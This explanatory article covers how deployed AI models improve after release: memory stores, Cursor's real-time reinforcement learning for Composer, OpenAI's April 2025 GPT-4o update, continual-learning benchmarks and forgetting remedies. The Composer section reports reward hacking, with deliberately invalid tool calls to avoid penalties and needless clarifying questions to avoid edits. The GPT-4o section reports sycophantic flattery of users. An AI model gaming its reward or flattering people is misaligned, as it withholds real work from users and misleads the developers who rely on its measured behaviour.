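The announcement contains the ratio but no scores, so the benefit could be large or tiny. Files could have raised Opus 4.8's score from 10 to 12 and Fable 5's from 20 to 26, or Opus 4.8's from 50 to 50.5 and Fable 5's from 50 to 51.5. Fable 5's gain is three times as large in both cases. Anthropic also doesn't say in the announcement whether the notes lasted from one game to the next. If they did, Fable 5 was improving with experience. Otherwise, the notes may mainly have made up for a limited context window.

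Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often as Opus 4.8, but a stronger player would get further even without notes. Either way, the result is about a model using its own files, so it isn't evidence that one copy's experience helped another customer's copies.

### Whose copies can read the notes

By default, memory is not shared beyond one account or organisation. ChatGPT's memory belongs to one user's account, and Claude Code keeps its notes on one user's machine. Anthropic requires a memory store in Managed Agents to belong to the same organisation and workspace as the session that uses it. If two firms correct the same mistake, each firm's agents can benefit only from their own firm's correction.

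Within that boundary, the developer chooses who shares what. Anthropic suggests giving all agents read-only access to a store for the whole organisation, and letting them write only to a separate store for each user. The accountant's colleague would then benefit from the per-item rule once someone added it to the organisation's store, and a mistaken note from one user's session would not spread to other users.

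A store can be shared only within the developer's organisation, but that organisation may serve many other firms. A company that sells invoice software could connect one store to all its customers' sessions, and a correction from one customer could then reach the others. This would also risk showing one customer's private information to another. Anthropic recommends separate stores for separate users, teams or projects. A lesson from such a store can reach other companies' copies only if someone copies it out or a developer trains on it.

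## Are any models already retrained on their users' work?

Some developers train models on what their users do, and at least one has released updated models several times a day. A deployed model's weights stay fixed during a session, so the copy at work doesn't learn, but the product may be running a newer version by the evening. The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. According to *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026), SpaceX's AI unit has owned it since August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November. Its engineers published their work on retraining under the Cursor name.

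### Learning when not to make a suggestion

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

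0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

On average, a suggestion has positive value only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40% it is worth 0.15, and at 10% it is worth −0.15, so at 10% training pushes the model towards showing nothing.

Cursor's Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor many user reactions to train on. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and nearly all the benefit came from seeing fewer bad ones.

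### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's larger model, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor described how it trains Composer on live use in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, and calls the method real-time RL (reinforcement learning). Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle with five steps:

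1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

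The whole process takes about five hours. Cursor released the new checkpoints through Auto, a setting that picks the model for the user, so a programmer could use several versions in a day without choosing any of them.

The speed also makes the training more reliable, because the sessions come from nearly the same weights that the training is updating.

Sending out the new weights is quick. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure supplier, explains that a training step changes only some of the weights, so a file of the changes can be about 20 times smaller than the full one-terabyte model. The file usually reaches a distant data centre in under a minute, and the servers there pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load it. Cursor uses the same system for real-time RL, so nearly all of the five hours must go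 on collecting data, training and testing.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

These improvements are real but small. If 100 sessions used to produce 10 dissatisfied messages, they would now produce about 9.7. Cursor doesn't give the starting levels, the number of users or the number of training cycles behind the figures. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they could improve without Composer becoming more useful. An agent can raise the share of its edits that persist by attempting fewer difficult ones, and at one point training pushed Composer in that direction.

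### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so received no negative reward. The engineers describe this as deliberate, but training could produce it without any intent. Suppose Composer makes a valid call 95% of the time on a hard task and an invalid one 5% of the time. Most of the valid attempts fail, so training makes valid calls less likely. The invalid attempts are discarded, so they are never penalized, and their share grows because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls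 in the data as negative examples.

In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a question with no edit couldn't be penalized. If, for example, an edit earns 1 when the user keeps it and −1 when the user rejects it, while a question earns 0, then an edit with a 40% chance of success earns −0.2 on average, and asking is the better choice. Tab's reward works in much the same way, which is useful because a programmer who is typing doesn't need a suggestion every time. But someone who has asked an agent for a change usually wants the change. Composer's reward never penalized further questions, so its editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the fall and modified the reward to stop it, but hasn't published the new formula.

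The engineers argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, where it simply raises the model's score, because real users notice that their work isn't getting done. The clarifying questions only partly support this. Cursor caught them because it was also monitoring how often Composer made edits, and a problem that no one was measuring could have lasted longer.

### Why Composer learns mostly in simulation

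Live feedback accounts for only a small part of Composer's training. In a simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt one task 16 or 128 times and reinforce the attempts that beat the average. A real user asks only once, and if they reject the result, the software can't easily distinguish a poor attempt from a very hard task. This noise averages out only over large batches. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the live method is "pretty inefficient" and leaves expensive chips idle for long periods. Failed attempts also matter more when a customer is waiting for the result.

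Cursor also couldn't have built Composer this way from scratch, because people would have abandoned a bad model before giving it enough feedback. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage "the cherry on top" of the earlier training. For Composer 2, Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on a large amount of code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way but with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

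The five-hour cycle may also get longer. Most sessions are short, and Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours will get feedback less often, but each reaction will be more informative because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

### The slower route

More often, developers store what users do and train a later model on it. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trains its own models such as Mellum on data that users share. Jackson and colleagues call frequent updates unusual and say most other providers release a new model only every few months.

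Cursor has used the slower route too. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI unit, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release on 8 July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which records how programmers and agents work on code. Besides the user's approval or disapproval, a transcript shows what the user asked for and what the agent did.

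One mistake in that training run shows that a model can learn something specific to one company. An old copy of Cursor's codebase got into the data, and Cursor says this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, though it doesn't know how large. But a codebase contains far more material than a correction in a single chat.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given an unusually full account of how training on feedback can go wrong. Between May 2024 and May 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. The update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. Its responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

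ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

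A useful signal can change which behavior the total reward favors. Suppose, for example, that the total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and the ratings.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Users' ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if ratings count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest answer when the ratings carry less than a third of the total weight and the flattering answer when they carry more, even though the signals themselves are the same.

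The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on measures such as ratings and users' preferences between answers, and the new reward had trained the model on much the same measures.

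Jackson and colleagues write that if a reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better "by definition". That condition mattered for GPT-4o, because people rated answers by how much they liked them at the time, and OpenAI later concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The condition is easier for Cursor to meet, because a programmer often finds out within days whether a piece of code works. Someone who is encouraged by a chatbot to quit a job may give the answer a thumbs-up and regret the decision a year later.

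OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt, late on the Sunday after the release. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This replaced the new weights instead of removing the sycophancy from them, so users also lost any improvements the update had made.

### Whose work developers may train on

The rules depend mostly on whether the user is an individual or a business. OpenAI and Anthropic may train on individuals' chats if the users' settings allow it, but they exclude business customers' data by default, so the accountant's correction would probably not be used for training. Cursor users choose through a setting called Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, Cursor may train on their code, prompts and actions in the editor, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and a company's administrators can stop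 members from turning it off.

These rules probably exclude much of the work a model would need to learn from to do a job inside a company. They also mean that Composer is trained on only some users' sessions, though all users get the resulting model. A team that shares nothing still benefits from training on other people's sessions, but its own habits have no influence on the next checkpoint.

Anthropic's rule for Claude Fable 5 and similar models is to keep business traffic for 30 days but not train on it, even when customers reach the models through another company's service. Anthropic says it will log all human access to the data and, in almost all cases, delete the data when the 30 days end.

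Outsiders have trouble checking whether companies follow their own rules. In July 2026, when Grok Build was still a separate coding tool from SpaceX's AI unit, security researchers found that it uploaded users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test, the model needed 192 kilobytes, but the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes. The uploads continued even with the setting "improve the model" turned off, according to *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The company switched off the uploads and Elon Musk promised to delete the data, but no one outside could confirm the deletion. The uploads don't prove that the company trained on the code, but that same summer Cursor's staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data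 Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

### What reaches the other copies

Of all these cases, Composer's loop comes closest to Hinton's 10,000 people, but it meets the four conditions for pooling only loosely. A central training system changes the weights and replaces every copy with the new version, so no copy changes through its own work. The training averages lessons together, which dilutes anything that only one copy encountered. A session of 50,000 tokens is one part in 100,000 of a batch of 5 billion. The new version arrives within hours, while most developers take months. It is useful to other people only to the extent that they want the same things as the users whose reactions Cursor trained on.

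Suppose the accounting software trained its model the way Cursor trains Composer. The accountant rejects the entry for the ten laptops and explains that the threshold applies per item. The training software turns this into a negative reward for the model's answer. That number doesn't contain the explanation, so the update only makes the answer slightly less likely.

If most firms apply their thresholds per item, their accountants will repeatedly reject the same mistake, and over many cycles the model will probably stop making it. The accountant's colleague would then benefit, but mainly because thousands of strangers rejected the mistake. If half the firms use the invoice total instead, the rewards will favor opposite answers. Under the slower route, the transcript would at least include the explanation, but as one sentence among trillions of tokens.

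Live retraining can therefore spread a habit that many users reward, such as making fewer unwanted edits, far more easily than one firm's rule. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. A firm's own rules would count for more in that training, but if it changed the model's weights, the firm's copies would no longer have the same weights as everyone else's.

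## How much do AI agents improve with experience when their weights stay fixed?

Few developers retrain a model every few hours as Cursor does, so most deployed agents can improve only through their context and notes. A note can prevent a specific error, such as the laptop mistake. It is harder to tell whether an agent improves steadily over dozens of varied tasks, and researchers had no good standard test of this until 2026.

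### Why ordinary benchmarks can't answer this

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Testers normally start the agent afresh for each task and average the scores, so the result shows how well the agent performs without experience from earlier tasks.

Giving an agent a benchmark's tasks in a row, without resets, doesn't show much about whether it can learn from experience. Parth Asawa, who works on continual learning at the University of California, Berkeley, compares this to a maths contest in Snorkel AI's talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026): solving the first problem probably won't help someone much with the second. Benchmark designers choose tasks to be independent, so an agent that fails to improve may have had nothing to learn.

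A strong model can also earn a high average score while learning little. Suppose agent A averages 0.82 over a series of tasks and agent B averages 0.55. If A would have averaged 0.80 with a reset before every task, and B only 0.40, then experience added 0.02 to A's score and 0.15 to B's. Researchers can only tell that B learned more by running both agents a second time with resets.

### Six assignments with something to discover

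*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes that second run in its test. The benchmark has 301 problems, divided into six assignments that are each a sequence of related problems. Each assignment has a hidden structure that the agent can work out from experience, and the conditions change along the way.

| Assignment | Problems | What the agent can discover | What changes |
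|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | How an unfamiliar database names and stores things | The database gets a new layout after question 20 |
| Software repair | 19 | Where the important code is and how to test it | A second codebase replaces the first |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, even when silent | More channels become active |
| Disease studies | 20 | What determines survival in a fictional disease | Each study measures different things in different people |
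| Poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed habits | The opponent changes four times |
| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices | The agent sees a different store's data |

The hidden structure has to be specific to the assignment, because a well-trained model might already know anything more general. Two or three specialists in each field also checked that the work was realistic and that practice should help.

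In the database assignment, the agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews and can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right answer scores 1 − (queries used)/15. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. One question asks how many electronics reviews come from verified purchases. An agent that has already learned which table and column to use needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent new to the database needs two or three and scores 0.87 or 0.80.

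After question 20, the electronics table gains a column of updated prices, but the old price column stays. An agent that reuses its earlier query will therefore get a plausible but outdated price.

### How the benchmark measures gain

Each system works through every assignment with its experience intact and also attempts each problem after a full reset. The gain is the difference between the two scores. A hard problem lowers both scores, so it doesn't distort the comparison. Because the assignments use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room the system had to improve:

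normalised gain = (score with experience − score with resets) / (maximum score − score with resets)

Agent B scored 0.55 with experience and 0.40 with resets. If the maximum is 1.00, it gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, a normalised gain of 0.25. Agent A gained 0.02 of a possible 0.20, a normalised gain of 0.10.

A weak system can show a high gain because it starts badly and then recovers, so the benchmark also reports a normalised reward. This uses the same formula but compares every system's score with experience to the reset score of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A reward of 0% means that a system with all its experience does only as well as GPT-5.4 with none.

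### The simplest method did best

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems built on five models. Some simply kept the full history in context. Others had a notepad that the model rewrote as it went, or one of two dedicated memory systems: Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex summarised their history when it grew long. These are the paper's results for the two models it tested most widely:

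| System | Gain | Reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |

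Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain and the highest reward. With GPT-5.4, ACE cost more than three times as much as the full history and produced less than half the gain. The paper concludes that plain context beats dedicated memory. That is clearly true of ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched the full history on gain.

The order at the top is uncertain too, because the 95% confidence intervals for the leader's gain (±3.6 points) and Claude Code's (±5.7) overlap. Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, has slightly different figures. It lists a gain of 24.1% and a reward of 19.6% for the leader, and the same gain for Claude Code. It also puts Mem0 ahead of the full history for GPT-5.4, at 22.4% against 18.9%.

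### Where the improvement came from

The leader's 25.4% is an average of six very different results. Dividing the paper's totals by the number of problems gives the following scores for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history:

| Assignment | With resets | With experience | Maximum | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Database questions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
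| Radio monitoring | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Software repair | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Disease studies | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

Without the furniture sales assignment, the average would be only 16%. In that assignment, the agent receives one store's sales for the past year, and the company discards older data. An agent with experience can keep a copy, so by the fourth round it may have several years of figures from different stores, while the reset agent has only one year from one store. Radio monitoring is similar, because old scans show transmitters that are silent now. Much of the gain in these assignments probably comes from having more data.

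The agent improved least where it had to infer something that no single observation revealed. One poker opponent calls every bet and never bluffs, and a decent player would soon notice and bet more on strong hands. Against this opponent, Sonnet 4.6 won 2.64 big blinds (the game's basic stake) per hand with resets and only 2.83 with experience. In the disease studies, the agent also had to combine clues from studies that used different variables, and it received no score.

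Keeping notes could also hurt performance. With the notepad, Sonnet 4.6 had the best score of any system on furniture sales, but over 120 hands of poker it won 115 big blinds with experience, compared with 317 with resets. It may have applied notes about one opponent to the next, though the totals aren't enough to confirm that.

Agents can improve while their weights stay frozen, and they improve most when their experience consists of facts they can look up. The accountant's per-item rule is one such fact. Developing a feel for which suppliers' invoices tend to be wrong is closer to reading a poker opponent, which these agents did badly.

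### Stubbornness and overreaction

In an interview, Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa says that several agents inferred a false pattern early and kept relying on it despite repeated evidence against it. In the database assignment, they were slow to reconsider what they had learned, even after the software reported the new layout.

The paper also describes the opposite error. After scoring 0.945 on the furniture assignment, an agent decided it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. Its next score was 0.936. It then decided it had forecast too few and predicted growth of 16% a year, reaching 580 by 2040. Each score covered 75 forecasts and had barely moved, but the agent gave it more weight than years of sales data.

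Other agents had the right information but didn't use it. By the fifteenth disease study, one agent had seen studies that measured family history, education and memory. The fifteenth measured none of these, but 28 of the 36 patient groups were defined by such variables. The agent decided that those groups belonged to another study and gave all 28 the same survival estimate.

Asawa and colleagues also calculated how much of each system's gain came on the first problem after conditions changed, when only older experience could help. Almost none of the gain for ACE or for GPT-5.4 with its full history came on that problem, so nearly all their improvement came from practice under unchanged conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad carried over the most from earlier conditions. Its notes may have kept the general lessons and lost some of the recent detail.

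When asked why editable memory did worse than plain context, Asawa suggested that a model may be too confident in what it has already written, making new information harder to absorb. This was his intuition, and the experiments don't test it directly.

Keeping the full history may also have worked well because the tests are short. An assignment has at most 120 problems, so a system can usually keep most of what happened. An invoice agent that handles thousands of documents would run out of room and have to rely on summaries or notes, which did worse in these tests. The benchmark hasn't tested systems that update their weights, so it can't show whether they would do better.

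### Newer models take better notes

In late November, the leaderboard still listed only these twelve systems, all of which use models from spring 2026 or earlier. According to Snorkel AI, Anthropic's researchers also ran the newer Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark with a system that let the model manage its own memory, and it did better there than Opus or Sonnet models.

Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* traces the experiment to an article by Lance Martin, and Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* describes what the models did. Each question ran in a separate session, so a model could carry lessons forward only in its notes. Sonnet 4.6 wrote down failures and guesses but rarely consulted them. Opus 4.7 built a reference document but verified only 7% to 33% of its answers. In its best runs, Fable 5 verified 73% of its answers, turned what it found into general rules and consulted those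 rules on later questions.

These percentages measure how carefully the models kept notes. Measuring how much the models improved would also require a run with resets. The percentages are consistent with the Slay the Spire result, in which Fable 5 benefited more from its files than Opus 4.8 did. The weak results for notepads in spring may therefore be due more to those models than to notes in general.

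*SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work, using two agent programs that each had a built-in memory. Every model scored higher with each kind of memory tested than with none. But adding a separate memory system to the built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Developers can therefore be fairly confident that some memory will help, but much less confident that a more elaborate system will help further.

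### When old lessons don't fit the next task

Continual Learning Bench guarantees that earlier problems are relevant to later ones, a guarantee that real work often lacks. To see how much this matters, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of task series in *AGENTCL*. The controlled series was designed so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, an agent might write a function that reads dates and later need it inside a larger program. In the other series, nothing guaranteed that earlier work would be useful.

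The tasks covered coding, research and language reasoning. Differences in how well memory designs helped an agent learn were clear in the controlled series but barely visible in the ordinary series. Gains were often small in the ordinary series and on new tasks outside the series, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. This suggests that Continual Learning Bench's gains are closer to what an agent could achieve in a narrow, repetitive job than to what it could achieve in a varied one.

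In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents repaired code over twelve rounds and saved useful instructions, but an instruction from one family of tasks could hurt performance on another. With one memory for all tasks, the agents scored slightly lower on average than an agent that never updated its memory. When they retrieved only instructions from the same family, their average score was 0.055 higher than that agent's and 0.063 higher than with the single memory.

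Pooling lessons from copies in many workplaces could cause the same interference, unless something sorted the lessons by where they apply.

### A longer exam, without a reset run

*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on work closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 different roles. Each task has five assignments, or levels, that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old design for a processor core, and the agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect it. It then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, prepare a security review and write a notice for customers.

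To pass a level, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. If it fails, the task ends and the remaining levels count as failures. Each of 17 combinations of model and agent program ran twice. In the first run, the agent could submit once per level. In the second, it received feedback after a failure and could try once more.

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. In the second run, it completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median rise across the 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points, and the largest was 13.2, for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code.

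This rise can't be compared with the gain in Continual Learning Bench, because an agent with a second chance will pass more levels even if it forgets the feedback immediately afterwards. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and says that isolating retained knowledge would require a matched run that resets the agent's memory before each task. The 47.7% is the share of levels passed, so, like an ordinary benchmark score, it doesn't separate ability from learning.

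In the second run, the median system passed 55% of the second levels it reached and 80% of the fifth levels, although the later checklists were longer. This increase may not reflect learning on the job, because an agent reaches the fifth level only in tasks where it has passed the first four, and those are the tasks that suit it best.

The strict pass rule also makes the scores sensitive to grading errors. An AI grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of checklist items. If its errors were spread at random, it would misjudge at least one item on more than half of 27-item checklists. The errors probably cluster in a few difficult submissions, which would reduce the number of checklists affected, but the true pass rates could still differ noticeably from the published ones.

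### How well would a person do?

Neither benchmark has any published human scores to compare with these results. Snorkel AI, which helped build Continual Learning Bench, says it is working on a human baseline for some of the benchmark's assignments. The specialists who reviewed the assignments judged that practice should help, but their judgment doesn't show how much a person would improve.

A skilled person's gain would also fall short of 100%, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean that an agent learns a quarter as well as a person. In the database assignment, the maximum score requires 40 correct answers without any exploratory queries. Even someone who knew the layout perfectly would usually need one query to look up the number, and would score about 0.93. In software repair, the maximum requires fixing every bug in one step. Nobody has measured the gap between people and these agents, so any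 estimate of its size is a guess.

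## Why is it hard to keep training a model after release?

All the agents in those tests had frozen weights. The obvious alternative is to keep training the model while it works, for example by running each day's sessions through its original training pipeline. Goedecke points out that this is easy, but making sure the model gets better and not worse is hard, because people still have to back out of failed directions and rescue stuck runs. Several things go wrong when nobody does this, and researchers have found partial remedies for most of them, usually in models much smaller than commercial ones.

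### How learning one task damages another

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. For example, suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3.

After training on A, both weights are 1. The developer now trains on B alone, with a step size of 0.5. The network outputs 1 instead of 3, so the gradient is −2 for the first weight. It is 0 for the second weight because that weight's input is 0.

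| | First weight | Second weight | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After one step on B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After training on B to the end | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A solution to both tasks | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The network can no longer do task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on B alone never changes the second weight.

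### Replaying old material

If the developer mixes examples of A into the training on B, the combined gradient pushes the second weight down once the first weight's movement increases the error on A. The weights settle at 3 and −1. This method is called replay, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting.

Replay normally requires the old data, which may be enormous or secret. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, avoid this by having the model generate its own examples. They trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, each new task made the model forget the earlier ones. In a second run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it generate examples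 of the old tasks. With these mixed into the training, the model forgot nothing.

The method also worked on a real chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which the team trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced text much like its original training data. The team penalised any change in its predictions on this text, and the model's scores on three tests of general knowledge and science hardly fell.

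Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing in general text made the new data up to 1.87 times as effective for a model with 150 million weights. At that rate, 4 million tokens of new material are as effective as about 7.5 million without replay. In models with 8 billion weights, replay raised success at web navigation by 4.5%.

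But replay can't add capacity to a full network. If the toy network had a single weight, with an input of 1 in both tasks, no value of that weight could produce both 2 and 3. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. They trained a model with 6 million weights, which could store perhaps 3 megabytes, on 100 billion tokens of text. When they taught it more Spanish, its English got worse even with replay. Developers often train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run, so these models may be the hardest to keep training after release.

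### Changing only a few weights

Another remedy is to freeze the old weights and learn the new task with separate ones. If task B had a third input, absent from A, the developer could freeze the first two weights and raise the third from 0 to 2. The network would then answer B correctly, and its answer to A wouldn't change.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, apply this idea to a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They replace one block in the middle of the network with a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each hold a set of weights. For each token, the model uses only a few dozen slots per lookup. A new fact reaches the table in four steps:

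1. The model reads a batch of paraphrases of the fact, and software counts how often it uses each slot.
2. The software compares these counts with slot use on 1,000 batches of ordinary text.
3. It ranks the slots, putting those that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses at the top.
4. Training changes the top 500 slots and leaves every other weight alone.

The score in step 3 comes from document search, where it picks out the words that distinguish one document from others:

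score = (share of this batch's lookups) × log[(1,000 + 1) / (ordinary batches that use the slot + 1)]

A slot that gets 2% of the lookups but appears in only 9 of 1,000 ordinary batches scores 0.02 × log(100.1), or about 0.09. A slot that gets 5% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 batches scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The busier slot is probably used for something general, such as grammar, so the method protects it.

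In one experiment, researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested it on a different set of general questions. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, its score on those questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a common kind of adapter, it fell by 71%. With sparse memory fine-tuning it fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. Part of this advantage came from a simpler update rule, with which the other methods learned too little.

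This is a strong result, but it is about facts, which a developer could more easily keep in a file. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would eventually like a model to accumulate skills such as coding. They also built the memory layer into the model before its original training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and again reports minimal forgetting.

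### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice of training examples matters too. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, or reinforcement learning. When the resulting models were equally good at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their old abilities, while the others had lost a good deal.

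The explanation depends on how far training shifts the model's answers. A model handling the laptop invoice might have two ways to word a correct answer. Reinforcement learning rewards both, but a set of written examples might use only the wording the model rarely chooses.

| Answer | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitating the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expense", usual wording | 60% | 72% | 2% |
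| "Expense", rare wording | 20% | 24% | 94% |
| "Asset" (wrong) | 20% | 4% | 4% |

Both models are now right 96% of the time, but imitation has changed much more than it needed to. The standard measure of the change is the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

Here p(y) is the old probability of answer y and q(y) is the new one. The divergence is about 0.18 after reinforcement learning and 2.05 after imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot of everything else. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition task and 71% in language models.

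They then tested whether reinforcement learning was necessary. For the image task, they worked out the set of correct labels closest to the model's existing answers, and a network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. So the protection comes from staying close to the model's existing answers, which reinforcement learning does by default because it trains on the model's own attempts. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, although in a simplified calculation imitation caused less when the starting model had only one typical answer.

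This is good news for loops like Cursor's, but less help where nobody scores the work, as at the accountant's firm.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave image-recognition networks thousands of small, about equally hard tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse. In another experiment, a simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time.

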